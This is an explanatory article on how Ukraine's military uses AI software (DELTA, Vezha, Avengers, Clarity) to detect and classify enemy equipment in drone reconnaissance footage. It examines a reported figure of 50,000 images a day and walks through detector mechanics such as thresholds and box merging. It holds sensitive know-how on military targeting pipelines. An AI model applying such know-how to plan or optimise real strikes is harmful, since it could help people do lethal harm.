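# How the Ukrainian army uses AI to classify reconnaissance drone images

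## The report of 50,000 images a day

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have kept drones over the front to watch each other's movements. The drones produce far more video than soldiers can review, so the Ukrainian armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find enemy equipment in the video and label each object by category, such as "tank". The best-documented system belongs to Ukraine's Defence Ministry. It combines DELTA, a digital battlefield map with a drone video component called Vezha, and Avengers, software that recognises equipment in that video.

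In 2026 the Austrian newspaper Kurier reported that about 50,000 reconnaissance images a day pass through Ukrainian army servers, where AI distinguishes tanks from transport vehicles and combat units from rescue crews within seconds. These details are second-hand, so the report's exact wording cannot be used to settle what Kurier counted as an image or whose servers it was describing. One candidate is the ministry's system. Another is OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathered and analysed video from over 15,000 drone crews at the end of 2024, according to ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. The mention of rescue crews fits the ministry's system poorly, because the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets in the training data,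 but not rescue crews.

How much reconnaissance this figure represents depends on what counts as an image. Fifty thousand images could be 50,000 separate sightings along the whole front, or the frames from thirty-three minutes of video from one drone.

### Reconnaissance video and the software that labels it

A reconnaissance drone sends back images from its camera. A strike drone carries explosives and either drops them on a target or flies into it. Both sides use drones and loitering munitions (attack drones often called kamikaze drones) mainly for reconnaissance and for finding artillery targets, according to the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025).

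In March 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported from a Ukrainian brigade on how reconnaissance drones find targets for combat drones. Reconnaissance had spotted a civilian vehicle that stopped for a few minutes near a small cluster of trees. A soldier studied tracks that looked like an animal's but might have been left by a person fetching water, and decided to check them later. The brigade sends combat drones when it discovers a Russian hideout, but much of the work before then consists of looking at images that may show nothing significant.

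Kurier's report concerned software on a server that labels pictures from many drones, while people decide what to do about them. Some strike drones use AI differently, to stay on a target during the last stretch of flight. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, describes a failure of this kind of AI in footage from January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

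The case for such software is mostly about staffing. When the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine brought Vezha into DELTA, it announced that Vezha's developers were expanding the system to carry thousands of live broadcasts at once, from drones and other cameras. Watching just a thousand of them around the clock, with one person per screen and eight-hour shifts, would take 3,000 people, most of whom would spend most of the day looking at fields. Tired people also miss things, and the ministry says that Avengers reduces the risk of such errors. There is also too much recorded footage for people to review later. The archive that Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026 holds more than two million hours of combat drone footage, or 228 years of viewing, according to Ritters (2026) in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*.

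Readers need four terms to understand Kurier's number. A *stream* is the continuous video that one drone sends during a flight. A *frame* is a still image from that video. A *model* is a program that has learned from example images, in this case ones in which people have marked and named the equipment. A *label* is the category the model assigns to something in a frame, such as "tank" or "transport vehicle".

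Before the model can label an object, it has to find and locate it in the frame. Engineers call this step detection, and the choice of category classification. Kurier's pairs all concern classification, and accounts of Vezha and Avengers differ on whether the AI or a person does it. The Ukrainian government site Digital State credits Avengers with both recognising and classifying vehicles, in as little as two seconds. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the AI detects a probable object in the stream and a person then classifies it as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "howitzer" or unknown. If the second account is right, the AI in that system does less sorting than Kurier's report implies.

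### Images a day and streams a month

The number 50,000 was in circulation before Kurier printed it. At the 2025 Defense Tech Valley summit in Lviv, deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko said that fixed-wing drones along the front line generate over 50,000 video streams each month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. His figure counts video streams per month, whereas Kurier's counts images per day.

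Fifty thousand images a day is an average of one every 1.7 seconds, day and night. *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do*, an article from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, cites a 2025 ministry figure that Avengers could detect an individual object in 2.2 seconds. Even if a program spent 2.2 seconds on every image and processed them one at a time, it would get through about 39,000 a day. Two copies running in parallel could easily handle Kurier's 50,000.

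Myronenko's figure of 50,000 video streams a month works out to about 1,670 a day. An hour of video from one drone, at the common rate of 25 frames a second, contains 90,000 frames, nearly double Kurier's daily total of 50,000 images. The ministry does not give the average length of a stream, but if it were an hour, the streams would contain about 150 million frames a day, or 3,000 for every image in Kurier's report.

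The volume of data also indicates that Kurier's 50,000 images a day, whatever they were, were a small part of what Ukrainian drones record. Ritters reports that Ukraine adds more than five terabytes of footage to the allied archive every day, and Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) also gives the volume in terabytes. If five terabytes were spread over 50,000 images, each would be about 100 megabytes, many times the size of an ordinary compressed photograph.

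### What Kurier may have counted

#### Selected stills

The most literal reading of Kurier's report is that a person or program selects the pictures worth keeping, and that about 50,000 of them reach the servers each day. This reading fits because the report refers to images and its examples describe pictures with something in them.

Older counts of targets are consistent with the figure of 50,000 images a day but don't confirm it. In October 2024 the military was using Vezha to detect and classify more than 4,000 intelligence targets a day, according to the ministry statement quoted by Ukrainska Pravda (2024). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, a release from the same period, gives 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week, or about 1,700 a day. The lower number may leave out targets that are not equipment, such as positions and people.

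Either way, 50,000 is at least twelve times as many. Growth could explain part of the gap. The ministry's detection system was processing more than 100,000 streams a month by the summer of 2026, according to a release that the defence publisher Janes dates to 10 August. That is double Myronenko's figure from the year before. Repetition could explain much of the rest. According to the Modern War Institute article, drones may see a suspected position from several angles, and another crew may find the same equipment again elsewhere. If the number of targets had doubled since 2024 to about 8,000 a day, about six stills of each would account for the 50,000.

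The workload is also plausible. Troops add more than 8 million new objects a month to DELTA's map, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. That is roughly 267,000 a day, over five times Kurier's number. For OCHI, with its 15,000 crews, 50,000 images would mean three or four from each crew per day. But this reading rests on plausibility alone. The ministry publishes counts of streams, targets, map objects and strikes, but no daily count of selected stills.

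#### Sampled frames

At 25 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a program can save a great deal of computing by having the model examine only one frame at intervals. Kurier's images could be frames sampled this way.

This explains why a system that receives video would have a count of images. But at one frame a second, 50,000 samples cover less than 14 hours of video, a tiny share of a day's flying along the front. Spreading them over all the streams leaves long gaps between samples, as the following calculation shows, again assuming that each stream lasts an hour.

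| Streams a day | Basis | Time between samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 | Myronenko's 50,000 a month, 2025 | 2 minutes |
| 3,300 | 100,000 a month, August 2026 | 4 minutes |
| 75,000 | Streams carried by DELTA, summer 2026 | 90 minutes |

A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than a kilometre in two minutes. A model that analysed only one frame in that time would miss many of the vehicles that cross a drone's field of view, and the ministry says its system detects targets in real time. Sampling therefore does not explain 50,000 images a day as a total for the whole army, but it could if Kurier's source was describing only one server, one unit or a trial with a few dozen drones.

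#### A mix-up with the monthly streams

The remaining possibility is that the 50,000 images a day began as Myronenko's 50,000 streams a month. Matching round numbers are weak evidence on their own, but descriptions of this figure have changed as people repeated it. Myronenko spoke of fixed-wing drones. In its article of 1 October 2026, UNITED24 Media attributes the same 50,000 streams to Ukraine's unmanned systems in general, although it links to the ministry's page. In another article, it describes Vezha as deployed across "roughly 50,000 streams" without giving a period. A reader of that second article would have to guess the period, and a journalist writing for the general public might well turn "streams" into "images".

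To get from Myronenko's statement to Kurier's, someone would have had to mistake streams for images and a month for a day. The second mistake alone would inflate the rate thirtyfold.

However, only the first slip may have occurred. According to the ministry's release with data for June 2026, DELTA carried more than 75,000 video streams a day. Kurier's number is a third lower, so that release is unlikely to be its source. But if traffic was growing, an official could have spoken of 50,000 streams a day some months earlier, and Kurier's "a day" would then be correct.

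The 75,000 in this version is itself hard to interpret. The ministry's August figure of 100,000 streams a month comes to about 3,300 a day, less than a twentieth as many. Both figures could be right if DELTA carries far more streams than the detection system processes, but the ministry does not say so. The daily figure is also high for the number of drones. Ukraine launches up to 9,000 a day, according to Shevchuk in *The war in Ukraine has become a testing ground for combat robots*, a second-hand summary of another outlet's article. That would mean more than eight streams per drone. The system may count a new stream each time a dropped connection resumes, or fixed cameras may make up much of the total. In either case, a "stream" in that count would not mean one drone's flight.

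The mix-up is the best supported of the three readings, because only it starts from a number that the ministry is known to have published and that others have demonstrably altered. The evidence is still circumstantial, and the selected-stills reading remains a serious alternative. Any estimate of the number of wrong labels based on Kurier's figure therefore rests on an assumption about workload.

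### What remains undisclosed

The ministry has not published how many frames its models process per day or per stream, or the average length of a stream. Without these figures, outsiders cannot convert its stream counts into images, and the calculations above show how much the answer can vary.

It is also unclear which images are counted. Most reconnaissance footage shows empty ground. If the 50,000 include empty frames, the number of labelled objects could be far lower. If they include only frames in which the model found something, it must have examined far more than 50,000. The published figures don't show how many of the labels a person checks.

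The total may also count the same object many times. A tank that stays in view for one minute appears in 1,500 frames at 25 frames a second, and a second drone filming it would double that to 3,000. Readers can't tell from Kurier's figure or the ministry's stream counts whether that minute adds one image or 3,000 to the day's total.

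## The path of an image from drone to battlefield map

Whether that tank ends up as one entry or several depends on what happens between the drone's camera and the map that commanders use. Nobody has published a complete description of this route. The fullest account of the daily work is the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine. He saw parts of the system in use, but he is also arguing for the US Army to license DELTA. The best technical source is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, but its examples run only to the end of 2024, so parts of it may describe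 an earlier stage of the software.

### Who built DELTA, Vezha and Avengers

DELTA is the whole system, and most of the other names refer to parts of it. Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian military technology group, first developed it in 2015, according to Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026). ICDS's *Russia's War in Ukraine* credits Ukrainian companies and volunteer organisations more broadly, while InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026) names the Defence Ministry's innovation centre as DELTA's creator. All three can be right if the ministry took over a program that volunteers had started, which seems most likely. In August 2025, then defence minister Denys Shmyhal signed a decree extending DELTA to every level of the armed forces. He wanted it to become their only channel for exchanging data, Janes reported.

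Avengers also began with volunteers. In 2022, as Russian columns moved along Ukrainian roads, a team started collecting footage from fixed roadside cameras and trained its first models on it, according to CSIS. After Russian forces withdrew from the north, vehicles in most areas no longer drove freely past such cameras. The team switched to drone video, in which objects vary far more in size, angle and sharpness, and joined the ministry's DELTA project.

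| Name | What it is | What it does with the tank |
|---|---|---|
| DELTA | The battlefield management system as a whole | Connects the parts below |
| Mission Control | Records of drone missions | Holds the details of the flight that filmed it |
| Vezha ("tower") | Live video module | Carries the stream to people who watch it |
| Avengers | Recognition software inside Vezha | Detects it in the video |
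| Delta Monitor | Digital map | Shows it as a point |
| Target Hub | Module for planning strikes | Passes it to a unit that can attack it |
| Avengers Labs | Training platform with 5 million annotated frames | May later use its picture to train other models |

Press accounts often confuse Vezha with Avengers. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* credits Vezha with spotting targets, and RFE/RL (2026) describes it as the tool that both collects drone video and analyses it with AI. The ministry's definitions, which the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET reprinted in *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment*, describe Vezha as a video module in which people talk to each other and interpret footage together, and Avengers as the platform that detects equipment automatically.

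Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also been inconsistent. Its *Smart weapons*, published in August 2026, named Avengers Labs as the program that finds equipment in Vezha's streams. *What is the kill chain*, which the ministry published the same month, gave that job to Avengers and described Labs as the place where developers train models. The second version fits the rest of the evidence better. The distinction matters for reading the statistics, because the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs are training pictures and don't show how many images the army sorts in a day.

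### From the camera to the server

The crew enters its drone type, route and mission in Mission Control, according to *Over 150,000 digital reports* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Since early 2026, this has replaced two paper forms. No public source explains whether the software attaches these entries to the video. But something must link each stream to a unit and a place, because Andreasen describes users filtering streams by both.

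The tank's appearance in an image depends on which drone photographs it. CSIS distinguishes high-altitude reconnaissance drones, which private Ukrainian companies began making after Russia's 2014 invasion of the Donbas, from small aircraft such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, which fly short missions close to the ground. A tank may be obvious to anyone in a Mavic's picture but may be only a few blurred pixels in one taken from high altitude. CSIS says human analysts have particular difficulty with small objects in high-altitude footage.

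A drone's daylight camera records shape and colour. A thermal camera records differences in heat, so it also works in the dark. A tank with a warm engine stands out against cold ground. Some thermal cameras measure temperature well enough for an operator to judge whether a vehicle has run recently or is abandoned. CSIS cites the camera on the X10D, a drone from the American company Skydio, as an example. Fog, rain and snow can impair both kinds of camera.

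The drone then has to send its video to the ground by radio, which Russian jamming can interrupt. An earlier Skydio drone, the X2, used fixed frequencies, so jamming cut its range and broke its connections, and the company's reputation in the Ukrainian army suffered. Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German firm Quantum Systems, scans for a free frequency and switches when one is jammed. Crews can also use a second drone as a relay. If the link fails while the tank is crossing a gap between two tree lines, the server receives no frames of the crossing, so the recognition software there cannot detect the tank.

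The next leg, from the crew's position to the servers, is the least documented part of the transmission. Andreasen says soldiers open DELTA in a web browser on phones, tablets and computers, which suggests an ordinary internet connection, perhaps by satellite. None of the published accounts gives the delay between the camera recording a frame and the frame appearing in Vezha.

### An alert in Vezha

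In Andreasen's description, an operator has thirty live feeds on a Vezha dashboard, picked from a larger pool. They come from the crews supporting the operator's own unit and from neighbouring crews whose cameras cover the same ground. Because nobody can watch thirty videos closely, AI ranks the streams by how much is happening, according to CSIS. Streams that show fighting or moving equipment rank above flights over empty fields.

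Meanwhile, Avengers searches the video for equipment, but it may search only a small part of it. If the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine uses the same unit in all its stream counts, DELTA carries about 22 streams for each one that Avengers analyses.

According to CSIS, the team used the software selectively because analysing 30 or more frames a second takes a lot of computing power. When going back over recorded footage, the team used it only for blurred or high-altitude video and had people review clear Mavic footage. Andreasen wrote in 2026 that Avengers works continuously on all "connected" video. People have to spot any tanks in the rest, and he doesn't say how much of the video is connected.

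When Avengers finds the tank, an alert flashes beside the feed. Andreasen mentions boxes with probable labels only on drone crews' displays, when the software runs on the drone or in its control station. Vezha probably draws a similar box, since detection produces a position within the frame, but this is an inference. The ministry's figure of 2.2 seconds per object covers detection but not the time until somebody looks at the alert.

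The person who looks at the footage doesn't have to belong to the crew that filmed the tank. In Andreasen's example, the alert comes from another crew's video, and the operator then chooses a label that the picture supports. CSIS also found that people did most of the classifying and logging, sometimes with several working on one stream. This is further evidence that the AI sorts less than Kurier's report implies.

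How long an alert waits is unknown, but operators presumably fall behind when a sector is busiest, because many alerts arrive at once. The ministry has not published how many alerts operators reject or what happens to those that nobody opens.

### From an alert to a point on the map

After accepting the alert, the operator publishes the tank to a layer of the DELTA map, a set of objects that users can switch on or off and that only people with permission can see. According to Andreasen, the record can hold a picture or video clip, the label, the side the object belongs to, its coordinates, the time, the source and the handle of the person who reported it. Anyone who doubts the entry can open the picture or write to that person by secure chat. Andreasen compares this with American practice, in which a drone crew may read the coordinates over the radio and send a screenshot separately, and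 a soldier then types the target into another system.

The source of the coordinates is less clear. CSIS says that the early Avengers models worked out locations from metadata, the technical details stored with a recording. The usual method for a drone would be to combine its position and altitude with the camera's direction and calculate where the line of sight meets the ground. If a drone flies 1,000 metres up and points its camera at a tank 30 degrees below the horizon, the tank is about 1,700 metres away across the ground, and a one-degree error in the angle moves the calculated point by about 70 metres. Satellite-navigation jamming can add an error in the drone's own position. A correctly labelled tank can therefore appear in the wrong place on the map, and a strike crew that relies on that point has to find the tank again.

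The tank from the previous section, which two drones filmed for a minute, should now be one point on the map. How DELTA combines the sightings is the least publicly documented part of the process. Andreasen says that later sightings can be attached to the existing object, adding to its history, and that intelligence teams correct and refine the entries. This implies that people do at least some of the matching. If one drone films a tank at ten o'clock and another films a similar tank two kilometres away twenty minutes later, the pictures alone may not show whether there are two tanks or one that has moved. Andreasen also lists duplicate reports among the failures that American units would need to practise for, so he evidently doesn't expect the software to remove them all.

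The published totals don't show how well the matching works. Troops add over 8 million objects a month to the map and logged about 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, or about forty objects for every strike. Duplicates could account for some of the gap, but the map also contains obstacles, friendly drone activity and targets that nobody attacked. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gives the ministry's 70% detection figure as a share of "unique units". If that wording is exact, the ministry can count a vehicle only once, however often it appears, at least when it tests its software.

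### The strike crew and the check of the damage

Units use Target Hub when they want to attack the tank. They can create a target there or take one from the map, give it a priority and assign it to a unit, according to *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The module also shows which targets other units are already handling. This prevents two crews from using drones on the same entry, but doesn't help if the same tank has two entries on the map. The ministry's innovation centre built Target Hub with two other military organisations, with advice from combat units including the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade.

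By the account of Ukraine's 8th Corps, which uses the module, a scout or drone operator enters a sighting in DELTA, which lists the friendly units able to strike, and a command goes to one of them. Nobody writes a target report and sends it up the hierarchy, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*. A person still has to approve the strike, and Andreasen reports that senior commanders often delegate this authority to the commander responsible for the area.

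Most of DELTA's time savings probably come from this step. Arranging artillery fire by hand took 15 to 20 minutes or more after an observer found a target, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A tank driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in 15 minutes. With a shared map, an analyst can refine the label while a strike crew checks whether the target is in range and a commander decides on its priority. The ministry has not published a comparable average for strikes that go through DELTA, so the size of the improvement remains unknown. The 8th Corps claims a reduction from days to minutes, but it is describing its own performance.

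After the strike, troops upload the video to DELTA, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, verify the result. Averre reports 257,264 recorded drone hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January. The October total works out to about 8,300 a day. If each video took one minute to check, 18 people working eight-hour shifts could view them all, so verification is at least feasible. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment. This gives them a reason to film their strikes but also to overstate the results, so an outside check is necessary.

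A verified hit means that the drone struck its intended target, but a tank that was hit may still be able to drive or shoot. The decision whether to attack again has to be made quickly, so the crew or its commander presumably makes it from live video without waiting for Brave1. Because strike footage shows the target from close up, a reviewer doing the later check may also notice that the "tank" on the map was a truck or a decoy. Brave1 has not released a count of such corrections, if it keeps one.

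### What 12,000 a week and 90% measure

The best-known output figure for Avengers is still from 2024, when the software detected 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The count leaves out soldiers, trenches and dugouts, and the ministry did not say how many of the detections an operator had confirmed.

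The weekly figure probably also includes many repeats. Twelve thousand a week would come to 624,000 a year, far more armoured vehicles than any army owns, so trucks and cars must make up part of the total, and the same vehicles are presumably detected week after week. UNITED24 Media later wrote that the system helps to detect "thousands of potential targets each month". That sounds much lower than 12,000 a week, or about 52,000 a month, but loose wording is a more likely explanation than a steep fall. The ministry's releases from the summer of 2026 include figures for streams, map objects and strikes, but no newer weekly total of detections. According to a Reuters report on battlefield data carried by ThePrint, the ministry declined to give the agency any information about Avengers.

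The ministry announced the newer figure in August 2026, saying that AI was saving analysts up to 90% of the time they spend looking for signs of the enemy in photos and video. Some headlines applied the figure more broadly. The headline of InternetUA's *До 90% швидше* ("Up to 90% faster", 2026) extends it to striking targets, although the text limits the saving to the search. Censor.NET's headline, *AI saves Defense Forces analysts up to 90% of their time*, continues with "when identifying targets", which also covers more than searching for signs of the enemy.

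Ukraine's Ministry of Defence divides an attack into six stages, which soldiers call the kill chain: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, strike, and assess the result. The 90% reduction applies to the search in the first stage. Arranging a fire mission takes 15 to 20 minutes and starts only after an observer has found the target, so the reduction does not cut that time to two minutes.

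Even for an analyst, the time saved depends on how much of the shift goes to searching. Someone who searches for half of an eight-hour shift would save at most 3.6 of those four hours. The ministry's "up to" figure is a best case, and the ministry gives no average and doesn't explain how it measured the saving. It also doesn't say whether analysts used the saved time to look for equipment the software had missed. The ministry says Avengers finds 70% of the equipment visible in the video, so an analyst still has to search to find the rest.

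### Photo flights, OCHI and Palantir

Some images reach analysts without any live video. Fixed-wing drones such as the Valkyrie fly up to 20 kilometres deep and return with 1,500 to 2,000 photographs. Examining these by hand takes up to six hours. A Ukrainian program called Clarity cuts this to 20 or 30 minutes, its makers said in Mezha's *Ukraine has developed artificial intelligence to detect disguised Russian positions*. The software marks suspicious objects and shows the analyst which photographs contain the most. The analyst writes the report.

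This comes close to what Kurier described. The flights produce photographs, and 25 to 33 flights would produce 50,000. Clarity's stated speed is about one second per photograph, and its makers say it distinguishes military from civilian equipment. The time saved, 92 to 94% of the six-hour maximum, is also close to the ministry's figure. No source links Clarity to Kurier's number, and its makers have not said how many photographs the army runs through it each day. Still, photo flights are a plausible source for a daily count of images, which is hard to explain with the video systems.

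Like Vezha, the non-profit system OCHI takes in live video. Its developers built it in 2022 to show commanders the footage from all nearby crews side by side on one screen. They later realised that the video would be valuable as a record and began storing it. OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that the archive had reached 2 million hours and was growing by five or six terabytes a day, as ThePrint reported. He said AI could learn to spot targets from the footage, among other things, but this doesn't show that OCHI labels tanks on commanders' screens during a battle.

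Ritters' figures for the archive that Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026 are almost identical. It is more likely that people describing the ministry's data used OCHI's numbers than that two archives reached the same size, because an archive growing by terabytes every day should have been much larger more than a year after Dmitriev spoke. If they did, the figure of five terabytes a day is a poor guide to how much data the ministry's servers receive. CSIS puts the military's intake from all its intelligence sources, including sound and text, at tens of terabytes a day.

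At a later stage, the Ukrainian military uses software from the American company Palantir to combine data from satellites, drones and other surveillance systems, analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), which draws on an early 2024 report by Time magazine. Without such software, commanders could wait hours or days for data held in unconnected systems. An analyst might use it to connect the tank in a drone video with a satellite image of a depot and an intelligence report about a unit. DELTA also combines sources, so the two overlap. There is no public information on whether Avengers' detections are fed into Palantir's software.

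### Recognition on board the drone

All these systems analyse pictures after they leave the drone, but a growing number of drones carry recognition software themselves. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems that apply AI and computer vision to strikes, and that it wants every drone at the front to have such capabilities. Small computers on these drones compare the ground with stored maps to navigate, recognise equipment and people, and keep the drone on its target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

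Unlike Avengers, ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on for strike drones, detects targets on the drone itself. The module is about the size of a bar of soap and contains a camera and a computer. According to CSIS, it detects targets and locks onto them from a kilometre away, and its categories include tanks, trucks, infantry and civilian cars. It has only one camera and little computing power, and the drone may reach the target within a minute. A server can run larger models, and analysts can compare its detections with other drones' video or older map entries. But the server needs a working connection, and its results help only if they reach someone in time.

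If Avengers labels a truck as a tank and the operator accepts the label, the error appears on a map that many units use, but any of them can open the picture and dispute it. Only the pilot can correct on-board software that locks onto the wrong object in the last seconds of an attack, and only while the video link holds. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often steer the final approach by hand, partly because they can tell when the software is tracking the wrong object.

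Reconnaissance drones are beginning to carry recognition software as well. Quantum Systems has equipped the Vector with an on-board computer and was developing target recognition for it when CSIS interviewed the company. A drone with this software can mark the tank on its crew's screen before any server receives the video. Andreasen points out that a drone can do this without being connected to DELTA. In that case, the tank appears on the map only if the crew enters it.

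## How a model tells a tank from a transport vehicle

Recognition software, whether it runs on a drone or a server, draws boxes around objects in a frame and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has not published the design of Avengers' neural networks, so outsiders cannot trace how it would label a particular tank. CSIS reports only that the team builds several small models, each for a certain kind of footage, because they are more accurate on drone video than a single large one.

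Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, come closest to describing such a system. Two of the seven authors belong to the ministry's innovation centre, which develops DELTA. The team doesn't mention Avengers but works on the same problem, finding military vehicles in compressed live video from reconnaissance drones. Their detector only separates military vehicles from everything else. That fits the Modern War Institute's account, in which the AI finds an object and a person chooses the label. But the team may have simplified the detector for the experiment, so we can't tell from the paper how Avengers divides the work between the AI and the person.

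### Detection, classification and identification

Suppose a drone films a BMP-2, a Soviet-designed armoured vehicle that carries infantry. Detection finds the vehicle and draws a rectangle around it. Classification assigns it to one category from a fixed list, such as "tracked armoured vehicle". Identification establishes what it is and whose it is, in this case a BMP-2 that Russian soldiers are using.

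A detector may locate a BMP-2 precisely but label it "truck". Even a correct label doesn't identify the owner, because both armies use BMP-2s. A painted marking might, if the picture is sharp enough. Otherwise the operator needs other evidence, such as the vehicle's position, the direction it came from or an intelligence report. A warm engine in a thermal image is better evidence that the vehicle is in use than its shape is.

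Detection and classification also have separate error rates. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025), a civilian study using a drone at 200 metres, reports 90.8% accuracy for detecting vehicles and 90.3% for classifying them by type. If the second figure covers only detected vehicles, the system detected and correctly classified about 82% of all vehicles. Buses were the easiest to classify because of their distinctive shape and size. A tank should likewise be easier to tell from a truck than from another tracked vehicle with a turret.

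### From the frame to candidate boxes

A detector first resizes the frame. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues tested eight families of current detectors, all with an input of 640 by 640 pixels. A full-HD frame is 1,920 pixels wide, so shrinking it to fit leaves a third of the pixels in each direction. Developers can avoid this loss by cutting the frame into six tiles and analysing each at full resolution, but this takes about six times as much computing.

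Next, the model calculates *features*, numbers that describe patterns in the image. Most detectors use convolution. They lay a small grid of weights, often three by three, over the pixels, multiply each pixel by the weight above it, add up the results and move the grid along. A grid with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right produces a large number where dark ground meets the bright side of a vehicle. The next layer repeats the operation on the first layer's numbers, so later layers can detect combinations of edges, such as a row of wheels or a barrel sticking out of a turret. The computer sets the weights itself during training, adjusting them until the model's boxes and labels come close to those that people added to the example images.

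The model uses the features to calculate candidate boxes. Many detectors divide the frame into cells and calculate one box for each cell. A common arrangement uses grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, which produce 8,400 candidates per frame, nearly all of them on empty ground. Each candidate has four numbers for the position and size of the box, plus a score for each category. The best-known detectors of this kind are the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series. They compute boxes and scores in a single pass through one network, which made them fast enough for live video.

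### Category scores and the threshold

Suppose the raw scores for one box are 2 for "tank", 1 for "transport vehicle" and 0 for "artillery". Many classifiers convert raw scores into shares that add up to one, using the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score of category i, n is the number of categories and exp is the exponential function. For the three scores, exp gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. "Tank" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%, "transport vehicle" 24% and "artillery" 9%. The label is "tank" and the confidence score is 0.67.

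A confidence score of 0.67 does not mean that 67 out of 100 such labels are right. If training had produced raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking would be the same but the confidence score would be 0.87. To find out how often labels with a score near 0.67 are correct, developers have to test the model on many objects whose type they know. The ministry has not published the results of such a test for Avengers.

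The detector then discards every candidate whose best score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 the tank stays on the operator's screen, and with 0.7 it disappears. A lower threshold misses fewer real vehicles but lets through more false alerts, so whoever sets it decides which error will be more common.

### Merging overlapping boxes

Several neighbouring cells usually produce a box for the same tank. To decide whether two boxes belong together, the software measures their overlap, which engineers call intersection over union (IoU):

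IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. If two boxes each measure 12 by 28 pixels and one is 4 pixels further along the length of the vehicle, they share 12 × 24 = 288 pixels and together cover 384, so their IoU is 0.75. The software usually keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes of the same category whose IoU with it is above a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left.

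Merging overlapping boxes can go wrong in two ways. If a low camera angle makes one truck partly cover another, their boxes may overlap so much that the software deletes the second truck's box. And because many programs merge boxes only within a category, one vehicle can end up with two boxes, one labelled "tank" and the other "transport vehicle". Some newer detectors avoid merging because they are trained to produce one box for each object. Liezenga and colleagues' test included YOLOv10 and two versions of a design called DETR, which all work this way.

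In video, the system must also match boxes between frames, or a tank that stays in view for a minute would set off one alert after another. Kostiv and colleagues write that systems for live video typically analyse only around five frames a second, so a vehicle can move noticeably from one to the next.

The simplest way to match boxes is again by overlap. A 7-metre vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 2.2 metres between two analysed frames, so its old and new boxes still have an IoU of about 0.52. But a quick turn of the drone's camera can shift the whole picture by more than the vehicle's length, which reduces the overlap to zero. Kostiv and colleagues therefore trained their software to match vehicles by their appearance and the surrounding scene.

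Matching also allows a more flexible threshold. ByteTrack, a tracking method the same paper describes, first links high-scoring boxes to the objects it is already following, then accepts lower-scoring boxes if they overlap an object it would otherwise lose. A tank whose score falls from 0.67 to 0.3 as it passes behind a tree can therefore stay on the screen, although a new object with a score of 0.3 would not appear. The ministry says detecting an object takes 2.2 seconds, which would be long enough to compare eleven frames this way, but it has not explained what happens in that time.

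### Objects outside the category list

Softmax works poorly when an object fits none of the model's categories. Suppose the box contains a combine harvester and the model has only the three categories from the example. The harvester resembles none of them, so all its raw scores are low: −2 for "tank", −3 for "transport vehicle" and −4 for "artillery". The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as for the real tank. The harvester therefore gets the label "tank" with a confidence score of 0.67.

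Many detectors reduce this problem with an extra category for background. If background has a raw score of 0 in both cases, the harvester's share for "tank" falls to 11%, while the real tank keeps 61%. Others, including many YOLO versions, calculate each category's score separately, so the scores don't have to add up to one. The usual formula is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the raw score. It gives the real tank 0.88 and the harvester 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the harvester.

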